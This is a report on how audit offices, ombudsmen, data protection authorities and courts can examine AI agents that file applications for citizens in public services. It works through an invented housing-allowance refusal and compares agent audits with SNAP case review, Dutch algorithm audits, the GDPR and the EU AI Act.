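# Auditing AI agents that act for citizens in public services

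## What an AI agent acting for a citizen does, and who audits it

An AI agent for public services is a program that takes administrative steps in a person's name, such as looking up records, filling in a form, filing a claim or ordering a certificate. Ukraine has offered one to its citizens since the autumn of 2025, and the United Kingdom plans to offer one. People elsewhere already paste links to government pages into general assistants such as ChatGPT and ask them to do the paperwork.

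Most states have institutions that check how public bodies treat people, such as audit offices, ombudsmen and courts. When a caseworker handled an application, an examiner from one of these institutions could open the file, see which documents the caseworker had relied on and read the reasons she gave. An agent's file consists largely of software records, and the examiner has to work out from them which data the agent used and the reasons for the outcome.

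In this report, a *citizen's agent* is an AI system that acts in a citizen's name in a public service. The *authority* is the public body that decides the citizen's case and is legally responsible for the decision. The *operator* runs the agent and may be the authority, another public body, a company or the citizen.

### A language model that calls tools in a loop

*We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) examines what governments and vendors currently mean by "agent". The paper reserves the term for systems that combine a language model with tools, memory and retrieval to carry out actions, which excludes systems that only inform or advise.

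A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a register or send a form on its own. Developers therefore connect it to ordinary software that can run tools, such as one that reads the payroll register and another that submits an application. The software gives the model the citizen's request and a list of the tools with a short description of each. The model replies with text in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to give it, such as a personal identity number and a range of dates. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and passes the longer text back to the model, which produces the next call. This repeats until the model produces a closing message, or until the software halts it because it has reached a step limit or needs the citizen's confirmation.

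A *run* is everything the agent does on one request, from the citizen's instruction to the last action. Every action passes through a tool call, so the agent's software can record each one in the *agent log*. The system that receives the call can also record it. An *independent record* comes from a system that neither the agent nor its operating team controls, such as a register's own access log. Between calls, many models also write working text, called the *reasoning trace*, which may or may not reflect what actually produced the answer.

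Conventional benefits software reads the same registers in the same order for every applicant. An agent may read two registers for one person and three for the next, depending on what the earlier results contained. An auditor therefore cannot work out what happened in a given case from the program code alone, and also needs the record of that run.

Few services are "AI" from end to end. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. It separates types only where a technical difference changes what somebody can do, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic. One service can combine different types, such as an agent that fills in an application and a hand-coded rule that accepts or rejects it.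 Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of the research papers they reviewed drew conclusions more general than the studied system supported. Auditors could easily make the same mistake by blaming "the AI" for a refusal without specifying which part of the service produced it.

### One request, from instruction to notice

This example uses an invented applicant, Ms Lind, and invented benefit rules. She opens a government-run agent and gives it an instruction by typing that she wants to apply for a housing allowance.

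The agent needs a *mandate* before it can do anything with her data. This is a recorded permission that sets what the agent may do for her, with which data and until when. Her mandate covers the population, payroll and tenancy registers. It does not let the agent look at other data, such as her health records or bank account.

The agent then reads the registers. The housing allowance is open to people whose income averages no more than 1,400 euros a month over three months, and the rules exclude one-off back pay from that average. Ms Lind's employer had underpaid her earlier and made up the difference in the third month.

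| Month | Payroll register (euros) | One-off back pay (euros) | Income that counts (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Second | 1,250 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Third | 1,850 | 600 | 1,250 |
| Average | 1,450 | | 1,250 |

The agent adds up the payroll figures, divides by three and submits an application with an average income of 1,450 euros. The authority automatically applies its rule and refuses the application because 1,450 is more than 1,400. It then sends Ms Lind a notice with the grounds for the refusal. Those grounds, whether the authority stores them or sends them to the citizen, are the *recorded reasons*.

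She qualified on income, with 150 euros to spare. The case is awkward because almost every component worked correctly. The payroll register held the amounts her employer had paid, the agent's division was right, and so was the authority's comparison of the two numbers. The one mistake was to leave 600 euros of back pay in a total from which the rules exclude it, and that step produced no error message or odd-looking number. An auditor would want to know whether the payroll register marks back pay separately, whether the agent requested that information, and whether anyone had told the agent about the exclusion.

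She would also want to know how many other people it happened to. The agent filed 20,000 such applications that quarter. A caseworker who misreads the rule on back pay gets it wrong for the people on her own list, and a colleague may read it correctly. An agent that follows the same instructions in every case can repeat the misreading wherever the same facts occur.

### What the agent does and what the authority decides

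The agent prepared and submitted the application, and the authority refused it. Citizens have good reason to confuse the two acts, particularly when both reach them through the same chat window under the same government crest. If the agent displays "you are not eligible", that might be the authority's decision or the agent's own guess, made before any application was submitted. A citizen who gives up because of such a guess has no decision to appeal.

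An auditor has to follow a case from the agent's act through to the authority's. An auditor who checks only the authority's act will find that it applied the rule correctly to the figure on the form, even if that figure is wrong. Checking only the agent's act may uncover the wrong figure without showing whether it affected the outcome. Sometimes it makes no difference, since an applicant whose income counts as 1,000 euros can have an extra 600 in one month and still average 1,200.

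The distinction matters for responsibility even if the rule is automatic and the agent, by supplying the income figure, in effect decided Ms Lind's case. The authority refused her on the basis of that figure and remains answerable for doing so. How the blame should then be divided is less settled. Rystrøm and colleagues describe an active debate over whether to hold accountable the official who relied on a system's output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it.

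Unlike most human representatives, a government-run agent also serves two parties, the citizen and the state. A lawyer or accountant who files papers for a client works for the client, and a caseworker works for the authority, even where the law also obliges her to give advice. The government's agent acts in the citizen's name, but the state chooses its instructions, pays for it and decides what counts as good performance. If the operator rewards quick completion, the agent will tend to submit the figure of 1,450 euros without querying it. An agent set up purely in Ms Lind's interest would have asked her about the month that was 600 euros higher than the others, which would have taken longer and, in this case, cost the state an allowance.

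The conflict also affects how the agent uses data. Suppose the agent is reading the tenancy register for one purpose and finds a second adult at the address, which would reduce the allowance. A private adviser would normally discuss that with the client before filing anything. How a government agent handles it depends on the operator's configuration, which the citizen cannot see. Parazzoli and Monge raise a related worry about agents that look for benefits a person might claim. If the state runs such an agent in a loop, it is in effect continuously assessing the citizen. These problems can arise without bad faith by anyone, so an auditor should ask for the agent's instructions and performance targets as well as its logs.

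### Agents that governments deploy and agents that citizens bring

Parazzoli and Monge first distinguish agents by who runs them. When an agent is deployed *by* government, a public body procures and hosts it, controls the data flows and is accountable for it. An agent deployed *onto* government comes from outside, when a citizen uses a commercial assistant on a public website. The authority did not choose the model, cannot see the prompt and may have no record of the run beyond the requests its own website received, so examining these agents requires separate methods. A middle course may be forming, in which citizens use their own tools but log in through a government identity, or governments admit only certified agents through controlled gateways.

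Public services themselves currently limit how much outside agents can do. Parazzoli and Monge cite RADAR, a World Bank-led benchmark that covers 166 countries. In all of them, AI systems could describe public services better than agents could operate them, and the gap was no smaller in rich countries.

Parazzoli and Monge's other main distinction concerns autonomy, which they split into initiative (who starts) and discretion (how far the agent goes before it checks back with a human). A service can have much of one and little of the other. In Portugal, registering a birth at the maternity hospital triggers the family allowance. The system cross-checks eligibility across institutions and texts the family a proposed amount. Estonia has run a similar scheme for family benefits since 2019. Both schemes use rule-based triggers, so the state takes the initiative, but the software has almost no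 discretion and a parent still has to accept the offer.

Ms Lind's case is the reverse. She started it, so the agent took no initiative, but it used discretion when it decided what counted as income without asking her. The service's designers probably wouldn't have listed that step as a decision. Auditors who look for discretion only at obvious points, such as the final "submit", will miss it in steps like this one.

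Parazzoli and Monge add that an agent that combines initiative with discretion raises hard questions about what it can commit the citizen to, which of its steps are reversible, and who is liable if it files something wrong. Liability may also depend on whether the citizen saw the filing.

Agents also differ in how they get their knowledge of the rules. Some specialise in one field, such as tax or permits, and the agency that owns the service runs them. Others take any request and route it to the right service. A general agent can work from a machine-readable description of each service, written by the agency responsible, and Parazzoli and Monge report that the agents in Ukraine and Abu Dhabi take this approach. A mistake can then come from the description rather than the model. If the authority's description of the housing allowance left out the exclusion of back pay, any competent agent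 reading it would be liable to make Ms Lind's mistake, and replacing the model would not fix the problem.

### What the existing services can do

Ukraine's Diia.AI is the best-documented example. Diia is the state's portal and mobile app for public services, and the assistant appeared on the portal first. According to the OECD's catalogue of national AI policies, a user who writes "I need an income certificate" there receives the document in their personal account and an email when it is ready. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation wrote in *Just say your request* (2026) that by July 2026 users could ask the portal assistant, by text or voice, to explain the portal's services, find information about their sole proprietorship, check their insurance record or order an income certificate. Parazzoli and Monge say it covers more, including pension, property and tax records.

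The mobile app version of Diia.AI dates from 14 May 2026. *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, listed three services at launch: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and traffic fines. When a fine arrives, the assistant sends a notification to the chat and supplies a payment link, which suggests that the citizen still makes the payment. The service runs on Google's Gemini model and was in open beta at launch. The ministry stated that personal data stays within Diia's secured perimeter and does not enter the public Gemini model, a claim that an auditor would test.

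The usage figures count different things. EconoTimes, in *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026), attributes to the ministry the figure of 3 million people using the mobile agent to generate records and pay fines in its first month. The portal assistant, which had been running since autumn 2025, had by June received 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people. Message counts are a poor measure of how often an agent acts, because any message may be only a question. The portal assistant gives guidance on more than 150 services, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*, but the income certificate is the only document on the ministry's July list that a user can order through it.

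In August 2026 the ministry announced plans for Diia to suggest programmes and payments to people unprompted, InternetUA reported in *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026) (roughly, "Diia will itself start offering citizens the public services they need"). The suggestions would be based on data already in the registers, such as student status or membership of a category with special entitlements. The ministry aimed to launch the first such service by the end of the year.

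The UK government has two similarly named projects, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions, and another that is meant to become an agent. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots over 18 months, in which more than 10,000 users asked 26,000 questions about matters such as tax, benefits and visas. *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* (August 2025) set out the plan for the agent, which would fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. For someone moving house, it might update their driving licence, register them with a new doctor and add them to the right electoral roll. National rollout could follow from late 2027 if each stage of testing succeeds.

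The pilot is more limited than the plan. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is building it with the government and describes an assistant that gives job seekers career advice, helps them access training, explains what support exists and directs them to the right service. The assistant will also remember earlier conversations, under the user's control. Anthropic calls the system agentic, but the functions it lists don't include submitting applications. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported that use would be optional and that the pilot should begin later in 2026.

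Abu Dhabi's TAMM has the widest reported range, with more than 940 services according to Parazzoli and Monge. It retrieves information, answers queries about personal records, executes services and refers people to support. Parazzoli and Monge also describe Estonia's Bürokratt, an AI-based digital assistant that the country is deploying on top of its long-established data exchange between public bodies. They name no transaction that it completes, so their survey doesn't give enough evidence to count it as an agent by their definition.

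Ms Lind's agent is therefore somewhat ahead of the documented services. A certificate copies what a register already contains, and the typical failure is a wrong or missing document. A housing allowance, however, depends on how income is interpreted, and a failure can leave someone unable to pay the rent. The British plan to have agents complete applications would bring services much closer to her situation.

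### Who may examine the agent

An *oversight body* is an institution outside the authority that may examine it. There are usually several, their powers vary from country to country, and each would ask a different question about Ms Lind's refusal.

A national audit office examines whether public money and programmes work as the law intends, so it has little interest in a single refusal. It would ask how many of the 20,000 applications contained a wrong income figure, how many people lost an allowance as a result, and whether the authority had any way to notice the errors.

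An ombudsman investigates complaints that a public body has treated someone badly. Ms Lind could write to one, usually for free. The ombudsman would ask whether the authority handled her case properly, including whether anyone checked the figure, whether she could understand the notice, and what happened when she tried to point out the back pay. In many countries an ombudsman can only recommend a remedy, but one complaint may expose a fault that affects thousands of people.

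A data protection authority starts with the agent's register reads. It checks whether the agent had a legal basis for each one, stayed within the mandate, and collected only the data the application required. It also considers accuracy, because the figure of 1,450 euros is personal data about Ms Lind and misstates the income that counts for the allowance.

A court decides whether the refusal was lawful. It normally acts only when someone brings a case, and it rules on the decision in front of it, so it is slower and narrower in scope than an audit office. But it can overturn the refusal and bind the authority to its reading of the back-pay rule.

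Unlike the other auditors, internal auditors work inside the authority or the operator and report to its leadership, so they are not an oversight body under the definition above. They often have the quickest access to logs and staff, and may have spotted the problem months before anyone outside. An external examiner should ask for their working papers, but keep in mind that whoever commissioned the papers may also have commissioned the agent.

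Who operates the agent can matter as much as which institution examines the case. If the housing authority runs it, the examiner may be able to obtain records of both the refusal and the run that led to it with a single request. If another ministry runs it, the examiner may need two requests, under two sets of rules. If a private company runs it, an ombudsman with jurisdiction only over public bodies may be able to read the authority's full refusal without learning where the 1,450 euros came from.

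## How this audit differs from reviewing caseworkers and scoring systems

Auditors check a caseworker's work by taking a sample of her cases and deciding them again. A scoring system turns a fixed list of facts about a person into a number or a warning flag, so auditors test the system itself and how well its owner controls it. Both methods help in auditing an agent that acts for a citizen, but either could miss the mistake in Ms Lind's application.

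### Deciding a caseworker's cases again

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much they receive, and the US Department of Agriculture oversees the agencies. According to the department's *SNAP Quality Control*, the states together review about 50,000 cases a year, and the department reviews about half of those again.

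The procedure comes from federal regulations, published online as the eCFR. Under the *Scope and purpose* rule, each state samples households that receive benefits ("active cases") and households whose benefits it has denied, suspended or terminated ("negative cases"). The staffing rules disqualify anyone from reviewing a case if they took part in the decision, know the people involved or have discussed the case with the staff who decided it.

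For an active case, the eCFR's *Review of active cases* rule sets out roughly these steps:

1. The reviewer reads the case record and notes the facts behind the household's eligibility and benefit.
2. She interviews the household, normally face to face, and goes through its documents.
3. Where those documents fall short, she gets confirmation from elsewhere, such as a bank or a payroll listing. If two sources conflict, she has to settle which is right before she records an error.
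4. She compares the verified facts with the ones the agency used, and attributes each difference to the agency or the household.
5. She works out whether the household was eligible and, if so, whether it received the right amount.

The reviewer doesn't count a difference as an error if the agency correctly processed information from an appropriate federal source and that information was wrong. She also ignores small differences when classifying a payment as wrong. The threshold was $37 in fiscal year 2014, and it changes each year with the cost of a standard food basket.

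USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so a state that pays one household $100 too much and another $100 too little has made $200 of errors. Most errors are unintentional, so the rate does not measure fraud. States at or above 6% must submit a plan to correct the causes, and from October 2027 most will also have to pay between 5% and 15% of their benefit costs.

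The reviewer finds out the facts and applies the rules herself, so she never has to establish what the caseworker was thinking. An examiner could re-decide a sample of an agent's applications in the same way, without examining the model's internals.

Ms Lind's application shows where this would fall short. Because she was refused, hers would be a negative case. Under the eCFR rules, reviewers check negative cases mainly from the case record and contact the household only in certain instances. If the housing authority's record held only the form, a reviewer would see 1,450 euros against a limit of 1,400 and agree with the refusal. Reviewers routinely do the interview and payroll check, which would probably have revealed the back pay, only for people who received the money. The refusal would not enter the payment error rate either, because USDA counts benefits paid to households that don't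 qualify and wrong amounts paid to those that do, but not wrongful refusals.

Attribution would also be a problem. SNAP reviewers assign each difference to the agency or the household. A government-run agent worked out the 1,450 euros but filed it in Ms Lind's name, so the mistake would appear to be hers.

Another weakness of human review is that states check their own work. An older audit by USDA's inspector general, *FNS Quality Control Process*, found that states had used consultants and review committees to argue away individual errors rather than improve their decisions. States risked penalties if they reported accurately and could earn a bonus for a low error rate. The inspector general concluded that the published error rate was too low. An operator that reviews its own agent's runs would have a similar incentive to underreport errors, particularly if its contract or funding depends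 on the result.

### Testing a scoring system

A scoring system uses the same kinds of facts about everyone and stays the same between updates, so an auditor can test one version and apply much of what she learns to everyone it scored. She can examine its training data, compare its outputs for men and women, and recalculate one person's score from the stored facts. Rule-based software is even simpler to audit, because it has no training data and the auditor can read the rules.

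The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, has been doing this work since 2021, when it developed a framework of basic requirements for government algorithms. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, list the five areas of the current version: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. They think the framework should deal with bias separately from model and data, and they propose their own framework, which also covers language models. They point out that the standards audit offices ordinarily use were written before anyone had AI in mind.

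The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) selected algorithms that were in current use, affected citizens or businesses, carried a high risk and came from different policy fields. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. According to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), one of the three decided whether people were medically fit to drive, another matched traffic fines to number plates, and the third checked the regularity of benefit payments.

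Many of the failures were in management and oversight rather than mathematics. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of those two, the National Office for Identity Data, could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. The police used a crime-forecasting system without checking it for bias.

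One of the six was the algorithm that helps award housing benefit, which resembles the authority's side of Ms Lind's case. It pays out automatically when an application meets every condition and sends doubtful ones to an official. The court found weak IT controls at the department that runs it, so somebody could have altered the system or its data without permission. The finding doesn't show whether a particular tenant's application went wrong, because the court assessed how organisations managed their algorithms and didn't decide applications again.

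For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), a later report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, 167 of them experimental. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. The court also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk. Auditors of AI agents may therefore first have to find out which agents exist.

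UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefit, uses a model to estimate whether applicants lost their jobs through their own fault, which would bar them from the benefit. The model selects 70% of the files that caseworkers investigate, and UWV draws the other 30% at random. The caseworkers don't know which files are which. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW*, a 2025 audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), reported that caseworkers found culpable unemployment in 17% of the model's files and 5.5% of the random ones.

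The random share is worth copying in audits of agents. Without it, UWV would know what caseworkers found in the files that the model picked, but not what they would find in the rest. Not telling caseworkers which files the model picked also matters, because a caseworker who knew that the model had flagged someone might look harder for fault.

The court checked 55 risks at UWV and found most well controlled. The main exceptions were that IT controls were too loose to prevent unnoticed changes to the model, and that UWV did not actively tell citizens it was processing their data. UWV tested for indirect discrimination by age and sex, but not yet by race or nationality. Such discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages one group more than others.

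In May 2026 the Dutch court of audit asked for improvements to the algorithm that customs uses for export checks (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*, 2026). It also examined iTrechter, a police system that searches sensor data, such as number-plate scans, for patterns associated with crime. The court tested 48 risks, concentrating on a team that works on main roads, and found many of them under control. But it noted that the police had not carried out the legally required assessment of the system's effect on data protection (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*). Answering questions from parliament in June, the court added that the police had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data in about half of the profiles it examined, and had taken no measures against indirect discrimination (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*,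 2026).

### Comparing whole governments

Other audit offices have recently examined AI at a much higher level. Twelve members of EUROSAI, the European organisation of national audit offices, ran a joint project from May 2024 to December 2025. The members were from Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. According to EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), the offices voted on the topics and settled on nine: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, information security, digital maturity, government projects, staff and language technology.

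The project team turned the topics into more than 92 questions, which required yes-or-no, numeric or longer answers. The team grouped the longer answers under common terms so it could compare countries with different administrations and vocabulary. Some offices could not get answers to every question.

Fewer than half the countries reported a clearly defined AI budget. All the countries had a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. Every country was short of AI experts. Many reported that AI projects had raised productivity, but they did not consistently monitor results, and their measures often focused on efficiency.

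None of the nine topics concerns individual decisions or citizens' agents. The project compared countries, and the State Comptroller of Israel (2026), whose office coordinated it, described its subject as "governmental preparedness". A Swiss auditor presented research on "AI Agentic Auditing" at one of the project's meetings, but the title suggests the research was about agents as a tool for auditors.

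The findings still help an auditor anticipate problems. If a government has few experts and monitors its projects inconsistently, she should expect gaps in its records of what an agent did. EUROSAI also recommended that governments make their systems auditable enough to show that they reuse data lawfully, whereas at present they may only say that they do. An agent that reads three registers for one application would be a good test of whether a government can show this.

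### Why approval before launch is not enough

According to the iTrechter audit, a public prosecutor has to approve each profile before the police use it, and no profile may run for longer than a year. But the police do not monitor what hits lead to for the profiles that the road team uses, so nobody can establish how many hits officers followed up or how many of those produced a result.

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) describe a similar pattern in Germany. They interviewed six officials from six agencies: three federal, two state and one municipal. Separate units handled matters such as data protection and cybersecurity, and some could veto a project. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when a project started, used a new kind of data or added a feature. The officials did not generally think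 of oversight as continuing after approval. Relations between teams and these units were often adversarial, and some teams cut back their plans before submitting them for approval.

This fits agents badly because they take so many actions. Ms Lind's agent filed 20,000 applications in a quarter. If each involved three register reads and one submission, the agent took 80,000 actions, too many for a central unit that meets project teams every few weeks to check one by one. Schmitz and colleagues argue that the burden of communication between such units and the departments that run services is already prohibitive, and that agents would multiply it.

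An agent's behaviour can also change without a new project or other milestone. The supplier might update the model, another agency might rewrite its description of the housing allowance, or the payroll register might start to mark back pay in a different field. The unit that approved the agent may never hear of these changes.

The audit also requires two kinds of expertise. Staff who understand the back-pay rule work in the housing department, but those who can read an agent log probably work elsewhere. Schmitz and colleagues suggest giving operational departments more of the day-to-day oversight, with central coordination. They would keep some oversight at the centre because people who work alongside an agent may let it influence their judgment.

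This evidence comes from only six interviews. The officials were all German, and the researchers recruited them through a course on AI in the public sector that the first author coordinated, so the officials may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The interviews covered existing arrangements for digital projects, and the conclusions about agents are an inference from those. The inference seems sound because so much of the argument rests on the number of actions agents take, but the study cannot show how common the problem is. Schmitz and colleagues also report that there is no well-established framework for auditing agents.

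### What changes when an agent chooses its own steps

UWV can list every variable in its model and has written down why it needs each one. An agent's operator can list only the registers the agent may read, because the agent chooses among them during each run. Its choices also depend on the versions of the model and instructions in use that day, and language models commonly choose words partly at random, so two runs on identical facts can differ.

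Suppose testers give the housing agent 100 trial applications that involve back pay, and it calculates the income correctly in 95 of them. If the trials resemble real cases, the operator should expect about 5% of real applicants with back pay to get a wrong figure, but it won't know which ones. An ombudsman investigating Ms Lind's complaint needs to find out whether the agent requested the back-pay information in her case, and can learn this only from the records of her run.

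The table compares the three kinds of audit. "Replay" means rerunning a past case, either unchanged or with one fact altered, on the same versions and data.

| | Caseworker | Scoring or rule-based system | Citizen's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit examined | A decided case, usually from a sample | One version of the system | A run and the decision that followed it |
| Main evidence | Case file, interviews, documents from banks or employers | Model or rules, any training data, outputs across groups, IT controls | Agent log, independent records, mandate, versions in use, the authority's file |
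| Source of reasons | The caseworker's notes and the notice | The rule, or the variables behind the score | Recorded reasons, tool calls and sometimes a reasoning trace |
| Pattern of errors | Often scattered, but repeated where staff share a misunderstanding | Repeated for people with the same facts | Repeated where instructions or descriptions are wrong, scattered where runs vary |
| Questions possible afterwards | The caseworker can explain, if she remembers | The auditor can recalculate a score with the same or altered facts | The auditor can replay the run, if the operator kept the versions and data |
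| Who answers | The authority | The authority, with help from any supplier | The authority for the decision and the operator for the run, with help from the model's supplier and the register owners |

Because the pattern of errors is mixed, an auditor should use both random samples and targeted searches. Re-deciding a random sample of cases is a good way to find mistakes nobody has thought of. Once she has found one, such as the back pay error, she can search the records of all 20,000 applications for people in the same position, whereas with caseworkers she would have had to pull thousands of files.

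Responsibility is harder to assign than the bottom row suggests. The Dutch audit of 2022 found that two organisations had not agreed with their contractors on who was responsible for what, and each case involved only one algorithm. Ms Lind's refusal could involve the housing authority, the agent's operator, the company that supplied the model and the owner of the payroll register, and each could truthfully report that its own part had worked as specified.

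### Where human casework is no easier to audit

Agents should be compared with real caseworkers, not ideal ones. A caseworker often writes down her reasons after making up her mind, knowing that a supervisor may read them. If an auditor asks about the case a year later, she may give a sincere and tidy account of a decision she barely remembers. Researchers have found good reasons to doubt models' explanations of themselves, but auditors have never had direct access to a caseworker's thinking either, and SNAP reviewers do their work without it.

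Agents can also leave a fuller record than caseworkers. A caseworker who overlooks the back pay on a payroll screen may leave only a wrong total. An agent's software can store the exact request, the figures that came back and the calculation. An auditor could see from this log that the agent had requested only Ms Lind's monthly totals. She could then replay the run with the 600 euros removed from the third month to see whether the authority's rule would have accepted the result. She couldn't reliably repeat a test this way with a caseworker, who might remember the file.

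These advantages depend on what the operator chose to store and on the service being fully digital. Schmitz and colleagues warn designers not to assume that they can observe a whole process, because many public services still run through old and partly manual systems. If the agent passes a form to a clerk who retypes it, the agent's log won't show what happens after the handoff.

A caseworker's memory is unreliable, but she may remember things that aren't in the file, such as a telephone call in which the employer explained the unusual payment. A language model keeps no memory of a run unless its software stored one. If an auditor asks it the next day why it used 1,450 euros, it will generate a new answer from whatever records she gives it, which she could have read herself.

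## Setting the audit's powers, legal standards and questions

Before asking for any record of Ms Lind's run, an auditor writes down which laws apply, what questions she will answer and what evidence would settle each one. Otherwise, with 20,000 applications to search, she could find examples to support almost any conclusion. If the operator sees the findings before then, it can also reinterpret its promises to fit what she found, much as some states argued away SNAP errors that reviewers had already found.

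A law can help an auditor by setting a standard that the agent or authority must meet, or by letting someone, often the citizen, obtain records. An ombudsman cannot exercise a citizen's right to see her own data, but he can ask her to exercise it and share the reply.

The auditor's powers come mainly from the law that governs her institution. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets data protection authorities enter premises, inspect equipment, and order an operator or its contractor to supply information. The powers of audit offices and ombudsmen depend on national law. If that law doesn't cover a private operator, the auditor should read the operator's contract with the public authority, which may give the authority a right to the records that she can ask it to use.

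### The duty to give reasons

Most systems of administrative law require an authority to explain a decision that goes against someone. The Charter of Fundamental Rights places this duty on the EU's own institutions, and national law usually places it on housing authorities. The details of the duty vary considerably.

German social law requires an authority to state the main facts and legal grounds for a written decision. Decisions produced by automatic equipment are exempt if the circumstances don't call for reasons, but the citizen can still demand reasons within a year. French law requires an authority that uses an algorithm to disclose this in the notice of its decision. On request, the authority must also disclose which data it processed, where the data came from, and the settings it applied to the person concerned.

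Suppose Ms Lind's notice gives one reason, that her average income of 1,450 euros exceeds the limit of 1,400. That might satisfy a basic duty to give reasons. With a French-style request, she should also learn that the figure came from monthly payroll totals, and could then spot the back pay. The auditor has to decide in advance which of these standards applies, and a later stage of the audit tests the recorded reasons against the facts.

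### What the GDPR lets citizens and auditors demand

Article 5 of the GDPR sets the general standards for personal data. An organisation needs a lawful basis, must collect data for a stated purpose, and may use only what that purpose requires. The data must be accurate, and the organisation may not keep it in identifiable form longer than necessary.

The same article requires the organisation to be able to *demonstrate* that it complies. This helps an auditor because an operator with no record of why its agent read the tenancy register has a compliance problem even if the read was harmless. But the operator could cite the limit on storage as a reason to delete logs, so the auditor should ask for its retention schedule early.

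Article 15 entitles citizens to a copy of their data and information about its source and recipients. Where Article 22 applies, they can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, if a contract requires them, or if the person explicitly consents. Ms Lind lost an allowance through an automatic refusal, so the auditor should ask which law authorised the authority to refuse her without human involvement.

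Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice affect the scope of these rights. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (case C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the lender might not know enough to give one.

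The operator of Ms Lind's agent could argue, as SCHUFA did, that the agent only prepared a figure and the authority made the decision. But the authority relied on that figure at least as heavily as a lender relies on a score. The operator could reply that a score predicts behaviour, whereas an income average reports facts, and that the application was Ms Lind's own. It is therefore plausible but unsettled that the SCHUFA ruling extends to citizens' agents. The auditor can put the same questions to the operator and the authority without waiting for a court to decide.

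The second judgment, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to the data protection authority or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

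An explanation of this kind would have helped Ms Lind. Her recorded income over three months was 4,350 euros and the limit was 4,200, so she would have qualified with 150 euros less. Anyone who knew about the 600 euros of back pay could have seen the problem at once.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes a system's *deployer*, who uses it, from its *provider*, who develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A ministry that commissions an agent and uses it under its own name can be both.

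| Article | What it requires | What an auditor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | The design of the log and the events it covers |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Logs that the software company holds |
| 26 | The deployer must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also inform people if the system helps make decisions about them | Monitoring reports, names of overseers, logs and notices to citizens |
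| 27 | A public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | The assessment, including the expected harms and arrangements for complaints |
| 77 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation kept under the Act | Technical documents and assessments |
| 86 | A person can obtain an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Whether the deployer answers such requests |

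Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent launched this year could therefore run for more than three years before these duties apply to it. The auditor should list every change of model or tools, because any of them might make the duties apply sooner.

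The postponement covers Articles 12, 19, 26 and 27. Articles 77 and 86 are in a different chapter and have formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed, so an auditor would be unwise to rely on either article before December 2027.

The regulation also changed Article 77. A body that protects fundamental rights now requests documents from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, which obtains them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The body keeps any powers it has under other laws. A data protection authority clearly counts as such a body, but a national audit office may not. The amended Article 27 lets a deployer refer to parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights impact assessment instead of repeating them, so an auditor should request both.

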